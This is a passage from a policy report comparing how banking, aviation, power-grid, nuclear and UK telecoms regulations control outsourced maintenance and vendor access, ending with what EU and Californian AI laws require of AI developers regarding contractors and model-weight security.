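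For firmware, the rollout often matters more than the test. Meta takes about two months to roll out a network-card update, so one extra day of testing adds little to the time most machines stay exposed. An operator with a rollout that long can reduce its risk more by starting with the machines attackers can reach most easily, and by blocking the vulnerable interface on the rest until they are updated.

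## Banking and aviation rules for outsourced work

AI operators can largely decide for themselves whether to test a vendor's patch and for how long. Banks and airlines depend just as heavily on outside maintenance, but the law sets many of the terms. Banking law holds banks responsible for their suppliers' work, and regulators now inspect some of the largest suppliers directly. In aviation, regulators also license the repair workshops, and an authorised person must sign for a repair before the aircraft flies again.

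### What EU law requires of a bank

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), has applied since 17 January 2025 to banks, insurers, payment companies and most other financial firms. It covers the computing services they buy, including technical support that a hardware maker provides through software or firmware updates. Osborne Clarke's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2025) marks amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, but the rules below come from the original text.

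A firm that uses a supplier remains "fully responsible" for its own legal duties at all times. If a cloud engineer's mistake stops a bank's payments, the bank is still accountable to its regulator for the failure.

Each firm must keep a register of all its contracts for computing services and mark those that support critical or important functions. It must report new contracts to its regulator at least once a year and notify the regulator of any planned contract for a critical function. Before signing, it must investigate the supplier, look for conflicts of interest and consider how hard the supplier would be to replace.

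DORA also prescribes much of the contract. The table shows the terms most relevant to maintenance.

| Subject | What the contract must provide | Contracts covered |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The regions or countries where the supplier works and keeps data, with advance notice of changes | All |
| Subcontracting | Whether the supplier may subcontract critical services, and on what conditions | All |
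| Incidents | Help from the supplier, free or at a price agreed beforehand | All |
| Audit | Unrestricted access and inspection for the firm, its appointed auditor and the regulator | Critical functions |
| Testing | Tested contingency plans, and participation in the firm's simulated attacks | Critical functions |
| Exit | A transition period in which the supplier keeps working while the firm moves elsewhere | Critical functions |

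The firm must be able to end any of these contracts if it finds evidence of weak security, or if the arrangement prevents the regulator from supervising it. For critical functions, it also needs a tested plan for leaving the contract without interrupting its business. A bank that has never rehearsed the move may be unable to leave in practice, even if the contract allows it.

The audit clause has a similar weakness, because a small bank can hardly inspect a global cloud company. If a provider had 5,000 financial customers and each sent auditors for three days a year, about 41 audits would be under way on an average day. The European Union therefore allows other forms of assurance where an audit would affect other customers' rights, and it lets firms share a pool of auditors. For complex services, it also requires the auditors to have the right technical skills, which Microsoft's digital escorts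 often lacked. Pooled audits make the right to audit usable, but the provider still has far more bargaining power than any small customer.

Suppliers of other services will soon face similar contracts. On 18 September 2026 the European Banking Authority published guidelines on recurring services other than computing. Mondaq's *Beyond Outsourcing* notes that they keep an older rule against "empty shells", firms that have outsourced so much that little of the business remains in-house. The guidelines still had no application date on 24 November, according to Legal 500's *Beyond Outsourcing* (2026).

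### When many banks use the same supplier

Concentration risk arises when many firms, or many functions within one firm, depend on the same supplier. Suppose 100 banks each lose their cloud service for one day a year. If they use 100 unrelated clouds, each outage affects one bank's customers while the other banks keep operating. If all 100 use the same cloud, the yearly total is still 100 lost bank-days, but they all fall on the same day, and the whole payment system may stop.

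DORA requires each firm to weigh this risk before signing a contract for a critical function, but the firm may still choose the dominant supplier. A bank also can't see the whole problem from its own register, because two suppliers with different names may rent servers from the same cloud company, and the bank doesn't know what its competitors have bought.

The European Supervisory Authorities, three EU bodies responsible for banking, insurance and securities markets, can see more. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), they started from the data in firms' registers when they chose the first critical suppliers. They have to apply four criteria:

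- how badly a large failure would disrupt financial services
- how important the supplier's customers are to the financial system
- how far critical functions depend on the supplier, directly or through subcontractors
- how hard it would be to replace

On 18 November 2025 the European Supervisory Authorities designated 19 suppliers as critical ICT third-party providers under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes a mix of large cloud companies, data-centre operators, network companies and specialised financial technology providers. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, and PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* adds Deutsche Telekom, Oracle and SAP. The list also includes Equinix, which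 rents out data-centre space, and Kyndryl, which runs other companies' computer systems.

One of the three authorities leads oversight of each supplier. It can demand documents, question the supplier's representatives and inspect its premises, and the supplier pays the costs. It can then recommend security changes, including to how the supplier handles patches, updates and encryption. In some cases it can recommend that the supplier not hire a particular subcontractor outside the EU.

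A supplier that withholds information or resists an inspection risks a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. For a company with annual turnover of €100 billion, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day, or €500 million over six months.

These penalties do not apply to a supplier that cooperates with the inspection but rejects the recommendations. Suppliers have 60 days to accept the recommendations or explain why they refuse. If the explanation is inadequate, the lead authority can publicize the refusal. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to suspend the service or end the contract. But this threat, like the vetting of AI vendors, is weakest against the suppliers that are hardest to replace. The law tells regulators to consider the disruption to the bank and give it time to switch suppliers.

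Enforcement is also harder outside the EU, where regulators can inspect a supplier only if it consents and the host country does not object. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud providers could remain limited even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. Under DORA, financial firms may use a designated supplier from outside the EU only if it sets up a subsidiary in the EU within 12 months. That gives regulators a local company and premises to inspect, but the engineers who maintain the service may still work elsewhere.

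### British and American oversight of suppliers

The UK created its critical third parties regime in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. The Treasury can designate a supplier if disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* describes this test as narrow. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) then oversee the supplier jointly.

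The regulators' rules took effect on 1 January 2025. MLex's *UK 'critical third parties' regime to mark one year* reported that, as the first anniversary approached, the Treasury had still not designated any third party, despite warnings from lawmakers. In October 2025, with no third party yet designated, a fault at an Amazon data-centre region in Virginia disrupted services at British banks, including Lloyds and Halifax.

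The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026. They cover companies in the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026) reported a second group of five on 17 November, which brought the total to nine. The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* lists the other three firms as Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3.

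British oversight covers only a supplier's systemic services to financial firms. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026) adds that banks remain responsible for managing their suppliers. Within that scope, though, British regulators can recommend changes to the supplier and, unlike the EU's lead authorities, set binding rules for it.

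The United States has an older and broader law, the Bank Service Company Act of 1962. When a bank hires a company to do work such as bookkeeping or data processing, the Act lets federal regulators examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. Nobody has to designate the supplier before regulators can examine it. The agencies choose which suppliers to examine according to risk, and share the reports with client banks. The bank must notify its regulator within 30 days of signing the contract or of the work starting, whichever comes first.

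| | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers covered | 19 designated in November 2025 | Nine designated by late November 2026 | Any company that does covered work for a bank |
| Who selects them | European Supervisory Authorities | The Treasury | Bank examiners, by risk |
| Power over the supplier | Inspect it and recommend changes | Set binding rules, investigate and enforce | Regulate and examine the outsourced work |

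The American approach particularly helps small customers. A rural bank with 20 employees cannot audit its payment processor, but a federal examiner can do it on behalf of hundreds of banks. Regulators can also act against the supplier. In 2013 they made Jack Henry, a processor for many small banks, agree to improve its disaster recovery after Hurricane Sandy knocked out one of its centres.

The Act does not cover credit unions, which are member-owned lenders. Their regulator had a similar power over their suppliers until the end of 2001 and has since asked Congress to restore it. Many credit unions therefore have to rely on their own checks of much larger suppliers. Federal examiners also have limited time, so they may not visit most of the thousands of suppliers they have a legal right to examine.

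### Evidence from outages and fines

Regulators punish banks for their contractors' failures. In 2016 Morgan Stanley closed two data centres and hired a moving company to dispose of the equipment, although the company had no experience of destroying data. Some of the drives ended up on an internet auction site with customers' data still on them. A US bank regulator fined Morgan Stanley $60 million in 2020, and the Securities and Exchange Commission fined it another $35 million in 2022.

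British regulators have gone further and fined an individual. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a system run by a sister company, Sabis, and many customers could not use them properly for weeks. The regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. The next year they fined its former chief information officer £81,620 because he had not made sure Sabis was ready. These cases give executives a strong reason to question a supplier's assurances, though each penalty came years after the damage.

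The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) covers 3,383 major incidents reported by financial firms in 2025, or 0.18 per firm. Failures at third parties caused 29% of them, about 980. Cybersecurity incidents made up 10%.

Each affected firm files its own report, so one failure at a shared supplier can produce dozens of reports, and 980 is not the number of separate suppliers that failed. The third parties also include other financial firms and public infrastructure. The authorities left out about 15% of the incidents because those incidents had no final report by the cutoff date. The count suggests that dependence on third parties is a major cause of outages, but it covers only DORA's first year and cannot show whether the law has reduced outages.

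A failure on 27 February 2025 at TARGET, the service through which the euro area's central banks settle payments and securities, illustrates concentration risk. A core part of a storage system broke, the main payment system was down for about ten hours, and some people received their salaries and pensions late. The operators found no record of the same malfunction in similar systems worldwide, so an audit of the supplier would probably not have predicted it. They restored the service by switching to a second site and checking the data.

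Critics complain that rules such as DORA produce paperwork without making anyone safer, and firms' incident reports partly support them. Some firms entered a date in the field for money recovered after an incident. Almost 40% of reports listed no costs, although the time staff spent handling the incident should have counted as one. The European Supervisory Authorities suspect that some firms filled in the forms incorrectly.

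But the registers have already helped regulators identify suppliers that are critical to the whole system, which no single bank could have done. They are less useful for judging security, since a supplier can be listed in a complete register and still let former employees log in. In July 2026 the supervisors asked financial firms to manage the risks of frontier AI under DORA, but Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* explains that their statement put no new legal duties on the AI suppliers.

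### Approved workshops and the airline's responsibility

Airlines contract out a great deal of maintenance, including heavy airframe checks, in which mechanics take much of the aircraft apart to look for damage. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2008 that nine large airlines had sent 71% of their heavy checks to outside workshops in 2007, up from 34% in 2003.

Under US rules, the airline has primary responsibility for keeping its aircraft airworthy, even when it hires a contractor. It must audit its contractors and look for patterns in later defects. A 2015 rule also requires it to give the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a list of its maintenance providers, with their addresses and types of work, and to report changes monthly. In Europe, Regulation (EU) No 1321/2014 requires an airline to have an approved organisation that manages airworthiness. This organisation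 decides what maintenance each aircraft needs and orders it from the workshop.

An outside workshop that maintains aircraft needs its own approval. In the United States, it must be certificated as a repair station under Part 145 of the FAA's rules. To qualify, it must submit a quality-control manual and show that it has suitable premises, tools, technical instructions and trained staff. The certificate limits the kinds of work the workshop may do, and the FAA can suspend or revoke the certificate. European workshops need a similar approval under rules that are also called Part-145. Suppliers to financial firms need no comparable approval, and the FCA says that designating a supplier is different from authorising it.

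Aviation also has firmer rules on subcontracting. A US repair station may give approved tasks to a company without a certificate, but it must stay directly in charge and test or inspect the result. Its contract must let the FAA inspect the subcontractor's work. The repair station may not merely sign off on a complete aircraft on which other companies did all the work.

### The signed release

An aircraft mechanic follows approved instructions and records the work. If a mistake could endanger the aircraft, a second authorised person inspects the work, and US airline rules forbid anyone from doing a required inspection of their own work. This is close to two-person control, except that the second person must understand the repair. After the repair, a named person decides whether the aircraft can return to service.

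The person who signs off on maintenance for a US airline confirms that the work followed the airline's manual and passed every required inspection, and that they know of nothing that makes the aircraft unairworthy. The sign-off covers only the work done, so a mechanic who replaces a fuel pump does not vouch for the landing gear.

The European version is a certificate of release to service. The workshop authorises particular staff to issue it, and staff who release whole aircraft generally need a personal licence as well. Before the release, somebody must check that no tools or loose parts are left inside and that all the panels are back in place. The signer can refuse to release the aircraft and may lose the authorisation for signing carelessly, which gives them a personal reason to resist a manager who wants the aircraft back quickly.

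Aviation regulators inspect repair workshops periodically. European authorities normally complete a full round of inspections every 24 months, although they can extend this interval for organisations with a good record. FAA certificates for foreign repair stations expire unless renewed, whereas domestic ones stay valid until the holder surrenders them or the FAA withdraws them.

### When the release is wrong

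A signed maintenance record can be false. In May 1996 a fire brought down ValuJet Flight 592 in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. Mechanics working for the contractor SabreTech had removed old oxygen generators from other ValuJet aircraft. They signed work cards that called for safety caps on the generators, but nobody had fitted the caps. The generators then went into the hold of Flight 592 as cargo. US accident investigators blamed SabreTech, ValuJet's poor oversight of its contractor, and the FAA's failure to require fire protection in such holds.

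An Air Midwest crash that killed all 21 people on board in January 2003 shows how an inspection can fail when the inspector is too involved in the work. The airline had hired one company to run maintenance at its station in Huntington, West Virginia, and that company got the mechanics from another. A mechanic adjusting the aircraft's pitch controls skipped several steps, including one that would probably have revealed the error. The inspector, who was also training him on the task, allowed him to skip them.

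The inspector general has repeatedly found weaknesses in the FAA's oversight of contract repair. In 2003 the inspector general found discrepancies at 18 of the 21 repair stations visited, and in 2005 reported that airlines used about 1,400 facilities without FAA certificates, some for work critical to airworthiness. The monthly list of contractors, introduced in 2015, partly addresses the second problem because the FAA can use it to find these facilities. These findings are too old to show how well the system works today, but they show that for years the FAA certified repair stations without knowing enough about who was doing the most important work.

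The FAA also fines airlines for contractors' mistakes. In 2014 it proposed a $12 million penalty against Southwest Airlines, alleging that a contractor had improperly repaired the skins of Boeing 737s. Southwest settled for $2.8 million in 2016, about ten years after the repairs began.

Foreign repair stations attract the most criticism. At stations in the United States, the people who approve repair work need an FAA certificate, while foreign stations can use staff with suitable training or experience instead. American unions argue that this gives foreign stations an unfair advantage and weakens safety. FAA inspectors must also often arrange visits abroad in advance, which gives a careless station time to correct or hide problems.

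The usual defense of foreign repair stations is that they must meet the same repair standards, and that a local authority can visit them more often than an inspector from Washington. The United States and the EU therefore let each other's authorities do much of the inspection. In 2015, however, the inspector general concluded that the FAA had not implemented this arrangement effectively in Europe. Relying on a foreign authority makes sense only if someone regularly checks its work.

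In a 2024 law, Congress called for unannounced inspections of foreign repair stations. That December, the FAA issued a rule requiring drug and alcohol testing for employees of these stations who do safety-critical work on US airlines' aircraft. As issued, the rule gave the stations until December 2027 to comply.

The accident record suggests that outsourcing maintenance does not inevitably make flying dangerous. US airlines were already outsourcing most of their heavy maintenance checks in 2007, and between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of a flight operating under the FAA's main airline rules killed more than one passenger. Better cockpit warnings and pilot training may explain much of this record, so it does not prove that contract repair is as safe as in-house work.

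Even an honest workshop can fit parts that have forged paperwork. In 2023 airlines in several countries discovered that AOG Technics, a small London supplier, had sold engine parts with false release certificates. The mechanics who fitted them had no reason to doubt the documents. A repair shop uncovered the fraud when it asked the supposed manufacturer about one of the parts and learned that the manufacturer had not issued the certificate.

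## Electricity, nuclear and telecoms rules for vendor access

Banking and aviation regulators mostly govern the contract with a supplier and the finished repair. The regulators of North American power grids, US nuclear plants and British telecoms networks also set conditions on who may enter or log in, and on what the operator must be able to do while an outsider is connected.

### The North American power grid

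The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for the computers that run large power plants, high-voltage lines and control centres. They become binding in the United States when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Four of the standards contain most of the rules on vendors.

| Standard | In force since | Main duty |
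|---|---|---|
| CIP-004-7 | 1 January 2024 | Check and authorise people, and remove their access promptly |
| CIP-005-7 | 1 October 2022 | Control remote access, and be able to see and cut vendors' sessions |
| CIP-013-2 | 1 October 2022 | Plan for security risks when buying from suppliers |
| CIP-003-9 | 1 April 2026 | Apply basic vendor-access duties to low-impact sites |

Under another standard, CIP-002, each utility rates its systems as high, medium or low impact according to how badly their misuse would harm the grid. Control centres that run large parts of the grid are high impact. A plant that can generate 1,500 megawatts or more is usually medium impact, and most smaller plants are low impact.

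| Duty | High impact | Medium impact | Low impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks | Yes | If outside networks can reach the system | No |
| See and cut vendors' remote sessions | Yes | If outside networks can reach the system | Yes, since April 2026 |
| Detect malicious traffic | Yes | Control centres only | On vendors' connections |
| Supplier-risk plan | Yes | Yes | No |

A turbine maker's technician might therefore need a background check at a networked 1,600-megawatt plant but not for the same job at a 300-megawatt plant. The tiers spare small sites a lot of expense. Oddly, though, low-impact sites must now look for malicious traffic on vendors' connections, while most medium-impact power plants don't have to.

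Under CIP-004-7, the utility must confirm a person's identity and check seven years of criminal history before letting them log in or enter unescorted. It can rely on a vendor's check of the vendor's own staff if it has a way to verify that the check meets the standard. It must repeat the check at least every seven years, so a technician convicted of fraud a year after passing could keep access for six more years unless somebody noticed. When someone leaves, the utility has 24 hours to remove their ability to enter unescorted or connect remotely.

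For remote work, CIP-005-7 requires much of what an access broker does. According to *CIP-005-7 R2 & R3* (Ferris, 2025), a presentation for utilities in Texas, anyone connecting from outside must use multi-factor authentication and pass through an intermediate system, over an encrypted connection that ends there. The utility must be able to identify active vendor sessions and disable them. If the vendor is connected to equipment that controls access, such as the badge system, the utility must also be able to stop the vendor from reconnecting.

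FERC asked for these vendor rules in July 2016. Seven months earlier, attackers with stolen logins had remotely opened circuit breakers at Ukrainian power companies, cutting off about 225,000 customers. FERC also warned that an automatic connection between machines might reach grid equipment "without any access credentials", as quoted by Alrich (2016), a consultant who writes about the CIP standards. CIP-005-7 lets utilities see and cut these connections too. But it requires multi-factor authentication and the intermediate system only for sessions that a person conducts, so a turbine maker's server that collects readings around the clock can still connect without either.

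The standard requires utilities to have a method for cutting a vendor's session but sets no deadline for doing so. ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce the standards, advises in its non-binding *CIP Supply Chain Cyber Security Requirements in Depth* (2019) that utilities should be able to "rapidly disable" vendors' connections.

CIP-013-2 covers purchasing. The utility's plan must set out how vendors will report security incidents and known flaws, how the utility will check that software is genuine, and how vendors will tell the utility when one of their staff should no longer have access. It must also cover remote access that a vendor starts, and NERC's *2019-03 Supply Chain Comments Received* (2020) explains that the drafters meant every type of such access. But the standard doesn't govern the contract's final terms or whether the vendor keeps to them. A utility could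 ask for prompt notice of departures, fail to get it, and still comply.

### Small sites that share a vendor

Impact tiers are based on each site separately, so they understate the risk from a vendor that serves many sites. A turbine maker with remote connections to 20 wind farms of 100 megawatts each could affect 2,000 megawatts, more than the threshold for a medium-impact plant. Until 2026, the operator of each farm could leave the turbine maker's sessions unmonitored.

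NERC surveyed utilities in 2019 and recommended extending its supply-chain standards to low-impact systems with remote connections (NERC, *CIP-003-9 Technical Rationale*, 2022). FERC approved the resulting standard, CIP-003-9, on 16 March 2023 (Morgan Lewis, *FERC Approves Vendor-Focused Cybersecurity Protections for Low-Impact Systems*, 2023). It took effect on 1 April 2026 (ReliabilityFirst, *The Lighthouse*). British Columbia's edition takes effect on 1 October 2027 (WECC, *CIP-003-9 BC*).

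Low-impact sites must now be able to identify vendors' remote access, disable it and detect malicious traffic passing through it. They still don't have to vet the vendor's engineers. MRO's *Planning for CIP-003-9 and Vendor Electronic Remote Access* quotes the new section as applying only to sites "that allow vendor electronic remote access", so a small plant can avoid these duties by having the vendor visit instead. NERC has also written a stricter successor, and its *CIP-003-11 Implementation Plan* (2024) would give utilities 36 months to comply, because they may have to hire staff, redesign networks and buy equipment.

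### Fines for utilities

Regional bodies audit the largest grid operators at least every three years, and Ferris lists remote connectivity as a focus of their monitoring. The law allows fines of more than $1 million per violation per day, but actual penalties are usually far smaller.

In one case, a contractor to the Californian utility PG&E caused the violation by copying data from PG&E's network to its own. On the contractor's network, more than 30,000 records about PG&E's equipment, including server names and network addresses, were open to anyone on the internet for 70 days. In 2018, PG&E agreed to pay $2.7 million. The contractor paid no CIP penalty because the standards bind utilities and not their suppliers.

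The next year, NERC announced a $10 million penalty for 127 violations by an unnamed company, which news reports identified as Duke Energy. NERC rated 13 of the violations as serious. The penalty was about $79,000 per violation and roughly 0.04% of Duke's yearly revenue, so the embarrassment and the cost of fixing the problems probably mattered more than the fine.

### Unescorted access at US nuclear plants

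The operator of a US nuclear plant must screen everyone who will enter its protected areas without an escort. The current rule, section 73.56 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009), which followed a series of security orders in 2003. The rule also covers anyone who could harm the plant's safety, security or emergency preparedness by electronic means, "either on site or remotely" (eCFR, *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, current to 16 July 2026). A vendor's engineer who can change settings from another state therefore needs the same screening as one working inside the plant.

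Screening covers identity, credit history, references and the past three years of employment. A licensed psychologist or psychiatrist oversees a personality test and interviews applicants whose answers raise concerns or who will hold critical jobs. The plant also sends fingerprints to the FBI for a criminal-record check, which gives it better information than most private employers can get. Someone who fails can ask for the reasons, submit more evidence and have an impartial manager review the decision, but gets no access in the meantime.

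Nuclear plants depend heavily on travelling contractors, especially when they shut down to refuel. To avoid repeating every check, a plant's operator may accept all or part of a contractor's screening programme and use information that other plants have collected. But only the operator can grant unescorted access, and it remains responsible for whether the contractor's programme works. How much new checking a worker needs depends on how long they have been without access.

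| Time without access | Main checks before or after return |
|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | Consent, personal history and identity |
| 31 to 365 days | Background checks, though the employment check can finish up to five working days after access resumes |
| More than a year but less than three | Background checks before return, including employment during the gap, and a new psychological assessment |
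| Three years or more | Full screening, as for a new worker |

This saves time for honest workers and makes it hard for rejected ones to try another plant. A worker rejected by one plant cannot enter any other, even with an escort, until they pass full screening. If a plant or contractor learns something worrying about a worker, it must notify every plant where that person has access the same day it learns of it.

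The plant operator must audit off-site screening services, including those provided by subcontractors, about once a year. Contracts must let the operator visit unannounced and take away copies of documents. Plants can share these audits, as financial firms in the EU can share theirs.

### Watching for changes in behaviour

A background check covers only a person's past, so the rule also requires behavioural observation. Everyone with unescorted access, including contractors, must learn to recognise worrying behaviour and pass an exam on it, then take a refresher course or another exam about once a year. They must also report concerns about colleagues and promptly tell the plant if they are arrested or criminally charged.

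A reviewing official decides what to do about each report. If the official has reason to doubt a person's trustworthiness, the plant must suspend or end their access while it investigates. Anyone who spends more than 30 days in a row outside an approved programme also loses access. A contractor's employee who goes home between jobs must therefore stay in the employer's programme or repeat some of the checks.

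The duty to report is less useful in a crew whose members have known each other for only three weeks. People may also hesitate to report something that could get a colleague fired.

In 2010, Yemen detained an American, suspected of links to al-Qaeda, who had passed background checks and worked for contractors at several US nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008. The plants reported no sign that he had harmed them. The case is weak evidence about nuclear screening today, though it is sometimes used to argue against it. He left before operators had to follow the present rule, and he may have had no links to al-Qaeda while he worked at the plants.

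The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (June 2026) proposes loosening the rule. Audits of contractors' screening would happen every 24 months instead of 12, and audits of a plant's own programme every 36 months instead of 24. The commission would still have contractors' screening audited more often because plants see less of contractors' daily work. It would also drop repeat credit checks, which it says add little, and require fewer criminal-record checks at plants that join a government service for continuous alerts about new arrests.

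The commission estimates that its whole package would save industry and government about $45 million a year, at a discount rate of 7%. That total includes changes to drug testing, guards and fuel storage, so it does not isolate the cost of contractor audits. The commission set 27 July 2026 as the deadline for public comments.

### The separate cyber rule for nuclear plants

Section 73.54 requires a plant's operator to identify the digital systems that support safety, security and emergency response, and to defend them against the strongest cyberattack the commission expects plants to withstand. The operator must also train contractors in their security duties and assess the risk of a change to a protected system before making it.

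In January 2003 a computer worm entered the network of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio through a contractor's line that bypassed the firewall. The worm disabled a display of safety information for almost five hours. The reactor was already shut down, and operators could still read other instruments.

The commission's guidance now recommends that data flow only outwards from the most sensitive systems. A vendor can receive temperature readings from such a system but can't log in to it remotely. To change anything, the vendor has to send an engineer to the plant, where the rules on escorted and unescorted access apply.

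Plants also have to report certain cyber incidents under section 73.77, but none has ever done so; they have reported such incidents under the general rules for safety and security events instead. The commission proposes to merge the reporting systems and to remove about 19% of the security measures in its guidance, to concentrate on those that affect safety and security.

### Outside administrators in UK telecoms

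The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 requires public telecoms providers to reduce the risk of security compromises. The Electronic Communications (Security Measures) Regulations 2022, in force since 1 October 2022, set more specific duties. A code of practice, first issued in December 2022, describes how larger providers can meet them. Providers may depart from the code, but the regulator, Ofcom, can make them explain why.

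The code has detailed measures for "third party administrators", meaning outside companies that manage a network, other companies in the provider's corporate group, and equipment makers' support staff. Including the corporate group is sensible, since a parent company's engineers abroad can do as much damage as a contractor's.

If an equipment maker's engineer supports three mobile networks from one laptop, malware that reaches the laptop through one network could spread to the other two. The code therefore directs providers to require a logically independent administration workstation for each customer, along with separate accounts and management systems. "Logically independent" presumably allows several workstations on one physical machine if software keeps them apart, which is cheaper but less secure than using separate computers. The outside company must also use technical limits to stop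 any one user or system from harming more than one network.

Under the telecoms rules, outside administrators connect to a telecoms provider's network through a system that the provider owns and runs. They can reach only the equipment their work requires, and each visit is logged. The provider also needs a contractual right to exclude individual staff of the outside company. CyberIAM's *Telecoms Security Act*, from a company that sells access-control services, quotes a measure that makes privileged access "temporary, time-bounded" and tied to a ticket for a specific purpose. Administrators must not be able to grant themselves this access.

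### Running the network without outside help

The 2022 regulations also require a provider to have a written plan for keeping its network operating normally if a supplier, such as an outside administrator, stops providing services. The provider must also be able, if necessary, to run the network without people, equipment or stored data outside the United Kingdom.

The second duty depends on where people work, so a contractor's team in Manchester can count towards it but the provider's own employees in Bangalore cannot. A provider whose night shift works abroad therefore needs enough trained people in Britain to take over. The regulations also forbid access from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia to network-monitoring tools, which is a narrower restriction than the Pentagon's ban on certain foreign support for its cloud.

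Local staff cannot fix every fault that a supplier causes. In December 2018, customers on O2's UK network, which about 32 million people used, lost mobile data for most of a day because a certificate had expired in software from Ericsson, the Swedish equipment maker. A British team could have restored service quickly only if it understood Ericsson's software well enough to find the fault or had a working version to return to. Plans for losing a supplier should cover technical knowledge and earlier software versions as well as staff numbers.

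The UK sorts telecoms providers into tiers by turnover. Those with relevant turnover of at least £1 billion are in Tier 1, and other providers with at least £50 million are in Tier 2. Smaller providers must still follow the Act, and most must follow the regulations, but the government does not expect them to apply the code. Turnover is easy to measure, but it can understate the harm a small company could cause, since it may carry calls for a hospital or run equipment for a much larger network. The electricity tiers reflect potential harm more closely, though they work poorly for vendors that serve many small sites.

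Ofcom can fine a provider that breaks its security duties up to 10% of its relevant turnover. How strictly Ofcom will enforce the hardest measures is uncertain, because the original code gave the largest providers until March 2028 to complete them. The UK government laid its *Draft Revised Telecommunications Security Code of Practice* (2026) before Parliament on 3 June, starting a 40-day period in which either House could reject it.

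### Whether the rules reward paperwork

Many engineers complain that an operator can satisfy these rules by writing good documents, whether or not it could stop an intruder. The wording of the CIP standards lends this complaint some support. CIP-005-7 requires "documented processes", and its examples of evidence for the duty to cut vendors' sessions include a description of the method, so a utility might pass its audit without ever having cut off a live session. The complaint applies even more to CIP-013-2, because a utility can comply even if its vendors break their promises.

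The SolarWinds attack also showed a limit of supplier rules. In spring 2020, attackers hid malicious code in updates that SolarWinds then signed and sent to customers. About a quarter of the roughly 1,500 utilities that share security information with NERC said they had installed the compromised software. The first version of CIP-013 took effect that October, too late to prevent this. Its check that software is genuine would not have stopped the attack anyway, because the signature was valid.

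Other evidence suggests that documents matter when staff have to act on them. In June 2023 a fault stopped Britain's emergency-call service, which BT runs. BT's first attempt to switch to the backup system failed because the instructions were poor and the team didn't know the procedure. Ofcom fined BT £17.5 million the next year. The fault was in BT's own system rather than a vendor's connection, but a utility could have the same problem when cutting off a vendor if its instructions are poor or its staff haven't rehearsed them.

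Nuclear regulators require security staff at US plants to defend against mock attackers in drills, which can expose weaknesses that the written plan did not show. The CIP standards require no equivalent drill for cutting off vendors' sessions. A utility could run one with little effort by opening a harmless test session, asking the night shift to cut it off and timing the response. An auditor could then ask for the time as well as the written procedure.

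Nobody has published a good comparison of break-ins at operators that follow these rules and operators that don't. The extension of the CIP standards to low-impact sites might eventually allow a comparison of the years before and after April 2026. That comparison would still be difficult, because attacks are rare and sites that monitor vendors' sessions more closely will also discover more attacks.

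The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed replacing detailed instructions with required results in much of its physical security regulation, which is the usual remedy for paperwork. In *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements*, its chairman, Ho Nieh, argues that the old rules reflect past threats and technologies. The Union of Concerned Scientists responds in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the proposal is meant to save reactor owners money and would make plants easier to attack. The proposal would also reduce testing by requiring each member of a shift to take part in a full mock attack once every three years instead of annually.

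Inspectors enforcing rules based on results must judge whether an unfamiliar arrangement works, which is harder than checking whether an audit took place within 12 months. The commission may struggle to provide inspectors who can do this. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports unusually high staff losses at the commission, and Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the people leaving were the most experienced.

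## What AI rules require now, and which outsourcing rules would fit

Banks, airlines, power companies, nuclear plants and telecoms providers must follow rules on outsourced work, though some of those rules reward paperwork. AI developers have much more freedom, because the main AI laws in Europe and the United States require them to protect their models or publish a security plan but let them decide how to control their vendors. A voluntary European code has the most specific wording on contractors.

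### AI laws in Europe and the United States

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Article 55 requires their providers to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for each model and its physical infrastructure. That infrastructure presumably includes a rented data centre, so a developer would still be responsible for security if another company did the repairs. The Article doesn't mention contractors or set conditions for repairs.

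Companies can use a July 2025 code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter calls for background checks on "employees and contractors" who have access to unreleased model weights or might reasonably get it. That description fits a storage vendor's engineer well. The code also calls for companies to restrict entry to their data centres to people who need it. But a company may substitute other measures that achieve the same aims. It could also argue that a technician hired by its cloud host's subcontractor isn't one of its own contractors.

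California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how they prevent "internal or external parties" from changing or transferring unreleased weights without permission. This covers vendors whether a developer classifies them as internal or external, but the developer chooses the safeguards.

Developers must follow what they publish, so a promise to escort every outside technician would become a legal duty, and breaking it could bring a fine of up to $1 million. That makes such promises more reliable but also gives developers a reason to keep them vague.

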